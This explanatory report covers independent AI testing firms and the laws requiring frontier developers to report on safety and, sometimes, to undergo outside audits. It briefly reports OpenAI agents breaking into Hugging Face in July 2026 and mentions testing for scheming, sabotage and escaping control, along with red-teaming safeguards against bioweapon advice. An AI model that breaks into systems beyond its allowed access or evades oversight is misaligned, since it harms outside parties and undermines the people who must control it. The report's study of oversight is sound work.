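# Independent AI Testing Firms Under Mandatory Safety Reporting: Demand and Credibility

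## What do outside AI testers do, and who are they?

In third-party AI testing, an outside organization examines an AI model or the company that built it. Most of this testing concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies also test their own models and summarize the results in system cards, the technical reports published with new models. An outside tester may run its own experiments on a model, attack its safeguards, assess the evidence the developer has gathered, or check whether the company has followed a rule.

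Terms vary between authors, and several speakers at an October 2024 workshop asked for a shared vocabulary (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt since then to provide one. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, which is more formal, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

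Developers of strong models have to judge before release whether a model would substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Each kind of outside work addresses a different part of the claim that it would not, so this claim helps show how the kinds differ.

### Five kinds of work

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The tester needs access to the model, normally through an API (an interface that lets outside software send it queries). The tester often also needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model knows. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit based in California, received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain-of-thought (the text in which the model reasons before it answers), a setup guide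 and the company's answers to a questionnaire. An evaluation produces a measurement and the conditions under which it holds. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Developers use such results when deciding whether to release a model and report them in the system card.

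For biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the nonprofit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations that supplement the company's own. OpenAI also asked a panel of specialists to test a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they devised. The specialists scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Such results show what the model knows and how well it plans, but not whether a person could carry out the plan in a laboratory or whether the public version of the model would provide it.

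Red-teamers test the public version of a model, searching for ways to make it or its safeguards fail. They assume the model has dangerous knowledge and try to get that knowledge past its refusals and filters. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, red-teamed the biological safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It worked to a weekly schedule and used non-public tools, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company announcement. The developer's engineers use the successful attacks to repair the safeguards and design later tests.

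One reliable attack that extracts weapons advice refutes the claim, at least for the public product, but failing to find one proves much less. Brundage and colleagues take this asymmetry from penetration testing, in which testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission. They point out that if testers imitate a state's hackers and fail, a real state might still succeed.

Some testers work mainly from documents. They review a developer's risk report, which is its own written case about the dangers of its models, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. For one such review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic provided material that included a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewer produces an opinion, usually public, that the developer's managers and outside readers can compare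 with the original report. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Such a reviewer can find, without querying the model, that the company's tests are too easy to support its conclusion or that the report omits a plausible route to a weapon.

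Sometimes review is also the only practical option. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it needed to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to a high level of biological or cyber capability. Few organizations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment in-house and gave outside assessors several weeks to criticize the method. In response, it changed the procedure, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

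An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. METR proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The main example so far is the investigation that followed July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. The developer can use the findings to correct its training and monitoring, and outsiders get an account of the event that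 does not come from the company alone. An investigator could address the biological claim only if somebody had already tried to misuse the model, and could then establish whether the model's answers helped in that one case. Evidence that they helped would count heavily against the claim, but a negative result would reveal little about other users.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed a law, an industry standard or its own safety framework (its published plan for identifying and managing severe risks). The auditor needs records, test logs, minutes of decisions and interviews, and issues a signed conclusion for regulators, boards, insurers or customers. For the biological claim, the auditor could establish whether the company ran the tests its framework promises on the version it later released, and whether the responsible managers saw the results in time. The audit does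 not establish whether the model is dangerous, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

Compliance audits are also the least developed of the five. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of a frontier developer's internal processes or attitude to risk, and they wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. The closest case they name is METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. They count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

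Buck, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, divides the field differently in a note on the forum LessWrong. He mainly distinguishes generating facts, through capability evaluations, red-teaming and penetration tests, from analyzing existing evidence, as in reviews of risk reports. He thinks the skills differ so much that it is not obvious any one organization should do both. For example, he sees little benefit in having the people who test a company's network security work in the same organization as those who judge its overall risk. He also suspects that developers will produce most of the relevant facts in the most dangerous period.

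He also finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* could reply that an auditor who can only read what the company supplies will miss what the company never measured, and it does want auditors to choose their own metrics. But it accepts that one organization may lack the necessary range and suggests subcontracting and consortia, so the two positions are closer than they look. A small firm with one good biological test can be useful even if it can't judge a whole company, as long as someone else does.

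Two more of Buck's distinctions affect how a client should read a result. Some assessors ask whether a developer handles today's risks adequately, while others ask whether it is on course to handle larger future risks, which requires contentious assumptions. Assessors also differ in how they treat missing information. Giving a company a low score for not disclosing information gives it a reason to disclose, but can make the score less believable to people who know the facts. When the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible.

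### Reporting and verification

Developers report by publishing a safety framework, issuing a system card or filing an account of an incident. Verification means that someone else checks whether the information they supply is true. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to publish or file, which may or may not come with a duty to let an outsider check. At the 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said of the usual practice that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI.

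Corporate accounting has the same division of labor, with managers preparing the financial statements and an independent auditor examining them. Brundage and colleagues propose treating system cards as the counterpart of those statements. When a developer states in a system card that its model offers no serious help with biological weapons, it is reporting. It is still reporting if it adds that unnamed outside experts agreed, because readers cannot find out who the experts were or what they did. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors.

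Readers still have to trust the outsiders who verify a company's safety claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Buck calls the practice "evidence-laundering", though he says he does not mean this as a criticism and may change the name. The practice gives the public a conclusion it would not otherwise have, but readers cannot retrace the reasoning, so the conclusion's value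 to them depends on the evaluator's competence and independence.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside testing still concerns models. Even if every test of a public model supports the claim about biological risk, those tests cannot detect some other dangers. The company may also hold a helpful-only version, its staff may be using a stronger, unreleased model, and a thief who copied the public model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might retrain it until it no longer refused harmful requests.

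Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that harm can occur even if the developer never releases the model. They want auditors to examine information security, internal use of AI and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the model. A test result also applies to only one version of a model, and developers change their systems so often that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Governance and safety culture change more slowly, so auditors can examine them less often.

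An audited company's models still need testing. If an auditor found perfect records of a virology test, they would still need a biologist to recognize that the test was badly designed.

### The organizations

The field is small, with a few dozen organizations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Most of the best-known testers are nonprofits that specialize in one type of risk. METR focuses on models that act autonomously, SecureBio on biology, and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce studies model behavior and the quality of evaluations.

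Among commercial firms, Irregular tests offensive cyber skills, and OpenAI names it as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners. Vals AI runs benchmarks on professional tasks such as legal and financial work. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, a field called interpretability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work for OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is partly a research service.

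Larger firms from related industries have begun to enter the field. The consulting company Accenture works for Anthropic through Faculty, its specialist AI business. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* lists red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards among the services. An employee of UL Solutions, a product certification company, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper cites UL Solutions' predecessor, Underwriters Laboratories, as evidence that manufacturers will pay for certification voluntarily if buyers avoid uncertified goods.

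Two government institutes, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues cite these tests as examples of unusually deep access. But they doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision.

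| Organization | Legal form | Main service | Usual client or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Tests of autonomous ability, risk-report reviews, incident investigations | Frontier developers, without payment |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit as of January 2026 | Tests for scheming | Frontier developers |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Study of model behavior and of evaluations | Frontier developers |
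| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological capability tests and reviews | Frontier developers |
| Irregular | Company | Cybersecurity tests | Frontier developers |
| Vals AI | Company | Benchmarks on professional tasks | Developers and business users |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability | Developers |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguard tests | Businesses and governments; Anthropic |
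| UL Solutions | Company | Product testing and certification | Manufacturers |
| UK AISI | UK government body | Pre-release tests, red-teaming | Government; developers by agreement |
| CAISI | US government body | Pre-release tests, studies of released models | Government; developers by agreement |

Some assessors don't work for any developer. The Future of Life Institute publishes a safety index of AI companies, and the nonprofit SaferAI rates their risk management. Both rely mainly on public evidence. Testers can also examine a model without asking its developer. Of the fifteen model evaluations in the list that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, and all three covered the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen.

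### From informal trials to contracts

Outside testing of frontier models began informally in 2022 and early 2023. The team that became METR, then part of the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release as a trial of what an audit might involve. The team could not train GPT-4 further for the test and never had access to the version OpenAI released. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal understanding that the findings would affect the launch.

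Over the following year OpenAI relied heavily on individual testers. It says more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o between March and June 2024. Governments became involved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. That November the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 Scale AI became the first private company the American institute authorized to evaluate models on its behalf.

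Specialist organizations became regular outside testers during 2025. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as outside testers of its models. That November, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with such testers. The tests were also changing. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and asked it questions as a user would. Newer models act as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, so testers have to build an environment for them to work in.

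In 2026 testers began to examine developers' internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI run internally, and all four companies took part. After the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents that summer, Anthropic announced in September that it would host embedded evaluators, who are outside staff working within the company with access to some of its internal systems. It began with Accenture, and by mid-October six METR employees also had office space at Anthropic. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge it had signed with five other companies in September.

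## Which laws require safety reports, and which require an outside check?

As of early December 2026, California and the European Union require frontier developers to report on safety, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Few of these rules require an outsider to check the reports. Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. In the EU, developers that sign a code of practice commit to outside testing of their models, with two exceptions. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of these, but neither chamber has passed it.

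The three state laws use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million. The laws concern catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime, or escaping control. All three laws also exclude the same things, such as information already in public sources, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

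### California and New York: reports without a checker

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report is mostly basic product information. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the required contents as a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15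 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Two of these duties involve third parties. A large developer's framework must describe how the company uses them to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Its transparency reports must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) includes the words "if any" in its description of this requirement, so a company that used no outside evaluator complies by reporting that it used none. A system card can serve as the report, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The wording does not clearly require a company to name its evaluators or describe their access, so a system card that mentions unnamed outside experts would probably be enough.

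In California, a large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows the framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong verification requirement, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group has a point, since a skipped test is harder to see from outside than a missing document. SB 53 protects employees who report problems, which gives the attorney general another way to learn of a skipped test, but only if an employee is willing to come forward.

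California considered requiring third-party audits, but the enacted law does not include them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments that would have required annual audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, to give what the committee called a nascent industry time to grow.

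New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state initially passed an audit requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced much of the act's text with California's.

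The RAISE Act amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and Davis Polk's *New York Join California* (2026) also lists disclosure filings and incident reports among their duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows.

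New York differs from California mainly in who will supervise. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, so the reporting duties may become more detailed. But the office will receive no auditor's report, and the act has no whistleblower provisions to protect employees who contradict the company. Bill text published by the New York State Senate would restore an outside check by requiring an annual report from a third-party verifier, which would need state accreditation from 2029. This proposal is not part of the law that takes effect in January.

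### Illinois: an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its reporting duties closely follow those in California and New York and consist of a framework, transparency reports, risk summaries and incident reports. It also requires the audit that those two states dropped. According to NYU Stern, the technology industry lobbied fiercely against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

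The Illinois act requires a large frontier developer to retain an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

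Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor examines compliance with the act's obligations and assesses the internal controls meant to secure it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describe a narrower audit against the act's framework requirements. On Skadden's reading, an auditor might also check whether the company filed its incident reports on time. Crowell & Moring writes of audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a judgment on the safeguards themselves. The clause that DLA Piper (2026) quotes, "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", doesn't support such a broad reading. The safest reading for a tester is that Illinois requires a check on the company's conduct, and that the auditor will examine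 risks and safeguards as evidence of whether the company did what it promised.

Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act and that private parties cannot sue under it. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a software vendor's summary, lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for a lesser breach, failing to file a statement that identifies the developer and its owners. Illinois also gives employees more protection than California does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries to directors. Those summaries could help an auditor see where staff thought the company was departing from its plan.

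### Following a plan and having a good plan

A compliance audit may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. For example, a hypothetical developer makes two promises about biological weapons in its framework. Before each release, it will remove the model's refusals and give it a written virology exam. If the model scores higher than the average specialist, the company will release it only behind a filter that stops at least 95 percent of a standard set of attack prompts.

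A compliance auditor asks for the exam log and confirms that the company tested the version it later released. The model beat the specialists, so the second promise applies. The auditor finds a record of the filter test, sees that the filter stopped exactly 95 percent of the attacks, and checks that the responsible manager signed off before the launch. The company has followed its plan, so the auditor can sign the report without judging whether 95 percent is enough.

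Someone judging adequacy has to decide whether the company's safety framework is good enough, and it might not be even if the company kept every promise in it. An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting past the filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. After 50 attempts it is about 92 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may ban an account after the first few, so the assessor would need to find out how quickly the company notices such attempts. The assessor would also ask whether a model's score on a written exam predicts how much it would help someone in a laboratory, and what protects the public if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

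A company may also have a good reason to depart from its framework. Suppose it replaced the written exam with a harder laboratory exercise shortly before release but forgot to amend the framework. The auditor would have to record a deviation, even though the new test gave better evidence.

Judging whether a safety plan is adequate takes different skills from checking compliance. The assessor needs specialists in the risk itself and must decide how much risk is tolerable, which competent people disagree about. Illinois requires only the compliance check, but it also makes developers publish their frameworks, so critics can see how modest a plan is.

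### The European Union: outside tests of the model

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the outsider's main task is to test models. The act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will.

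Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. It must document its evaluations for the Commission's AI Office but doesn't have to publish them. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Article 55 does not require the provider to use an outside evaluator. A recital, which explains the law without adding duties, mentions internal testing and independent external testing as options.

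The commitment to outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the act, and those that don't must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

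Under the safety and security chapter, signatories test the model for each systemic risk themselves and also have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test it. The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk the developer already understands well. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks. That should exclude most new flagship models, leaving mainly smaller models and minor updates.

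The second exception applies when a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory may then proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of testers therefore weakens the commitment but does not stop a release.

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification if none took part. The public may see only summaries, which the Code calls for only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

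The external evaluators supply test results, which the signatory weighs against the limits it has set. They do not have to judge whether the framework is adequate or whether the signatory followed it. The Code asks for a regular review of both questions, but the signatory carries out this review itself. The AI Office can then question the result.

The Commission can also have a model tested without letting the developer choose the evaluator. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, which makes the regulator their client. It can also demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

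If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require safeguards or order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine providers, including for refusing access, up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so European fines could far exceed the million-dollar penalties in the American state laws.

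### The FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require both a compliance audit and a judgment of adequacy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers but replaces the states' single revenue test with two higher tiers. It measures both by revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, counting affiliates:

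- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

The spending test covers well-funded laboratories that sell little. A company that had trained a frontier model, spent $1.2 billion over three years and earned $60 million would count as large under the bill but fall below Illinois' revenue threshold. A very large developer would need both the annual audit and the continuing assessment.

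All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports that include how much they used third parties, and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which would limit how weak they could be even before an audit.

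The large developer's auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework. The report would describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, so the developer in the earlier example could explain why it changed its virology test. The auditor would also assess internal controls, such as whether the managers responsible for the framework had real authority. A lead auditor would sign the results, and the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. For developers that already qualified, the first audit would be due one year after enactment.

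Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would continuously assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. It would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

Under the bill, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion on whether those actions were enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.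 The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order.

The standard for adequacy is harder to apply than the timetable. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. One assessor might multiply a harm by its probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would then count as $100 million, which the benefits of a commercially successful model could easily outweigh. Another assessor might refuse to trade lives against revenue, or might put the probability a hundred times higher. The bill leaves the methods to regulations and to the plan that each IVO submits with its license application, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

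Assessments of adequacy would also start later than audits. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once the first IVO with capacity was licensed, very large developers would have a year to retain one. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days, that deadline would fall at least eighteen months after enactment. Each violation of the reporting, audit or assessment duties could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and breaching an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day.

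### Preemption and the bill after the elections

As introduced, the bill would probably end the Illinois audit before it began, if Congress passed it in time. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A developer could argue about what "new" means for a law already enacted, but the sponsors' intention is clear. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. States would keep general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchasing.

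Trahan has since changed course. On November 19 she released an outline that would make federal law a floor and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month. The Illinois audit could survive under this approach, but somebody would have to decide which state rules are more protective than the federal ones. That could be difficult for audits, because one law might have stricter rules for auditors and the other a wider scope.

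A separate proposal would freeze state AI laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator criticized such a provision in a "Frontier AI Act". But *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) attributes the freeze to the Great American AI Act, the broader House discussion draft that H.R. 9925 grew out of. H.R. 9925 as introduced has no three-year limit on its preemption.

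The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and a September copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In November the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers whose AI systems help build their successors (recursive self-improvement) would face extra disclosure and audits.

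Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Republicans still hold the White House, and the Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto on their own. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier safety rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A testing firm can plan for Illinois' audit date, but hiring staff in anticipation of the federal tiers would be unwise.

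### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies pledged to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for oversight. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Trump called the pledge morally binding, but it is not a law or a proposal for one, and no regulator or court can enforce it.

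The Accord may still create work for testing firms sooner than the statutes do, because the companies can act on it immediately. OpenAI has already tied its agreements with four outside assessors to it. But a company that abandoned its pledge would face no fine, only embarrassment and perhaps political pressure. Signing the Accord also does not satisfy Illinois' audit duty or the EU's testing duties.

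The table shows what each instrument requires and its status as of early December 2026. It omits California's SB 813 and AB 1405 because they concern who may do the checking.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What the developer publishes or files | Outsider required? | What the outsider must conclude | Maximum penalty | Status and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use risk summaries | No; large developers disclose the extent of any use | Nothing | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
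| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure filings | No | Nothing | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar reports, plus a summary of the audit | Yes, every year | Whether the developer complied | Attorney general enforces; $1,000 a day for failing to file the ownership statement | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
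| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notification, technical documentation, incident reports | No, but the Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts | Findings on compliance or systemic risk, if the Commission evaluates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
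| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Yes, with two exceptions | Test results for each systemic risk; no overall verdict | None of its own; the act's fines apply | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Framework, transparency and incident reports, redacted audit report | Yes, every year | Whether the developer substantially complied with its framework | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed; one year after enactment |
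| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | All of the above, plus redacted IVO reports and responses to them | Yes, continuously, by a licensed IVO | Whether risk mitigation is adequate | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed; one year after the first IVO with capacity receives a license |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | No legal filing duty | Pledged external auditor | No legal standard | None | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 |

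## What happened when earlier laws made outside checks compulsory?

The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, so evidence about compulsory outside checks has to come from other industries. New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and the EU makes its largest online platforms hire an auditor every year. Two older and much larger schemes cover medical devices in the EU and the financial controls of American public companies. In all four, the company that needs the check pays for it, as with credit-rating agencies and the pollution auditors researchers studied in Gujarat, India. The amount and quality of the work these laws created varied greatly.

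### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members the tool selects, divided by the same share for the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure.

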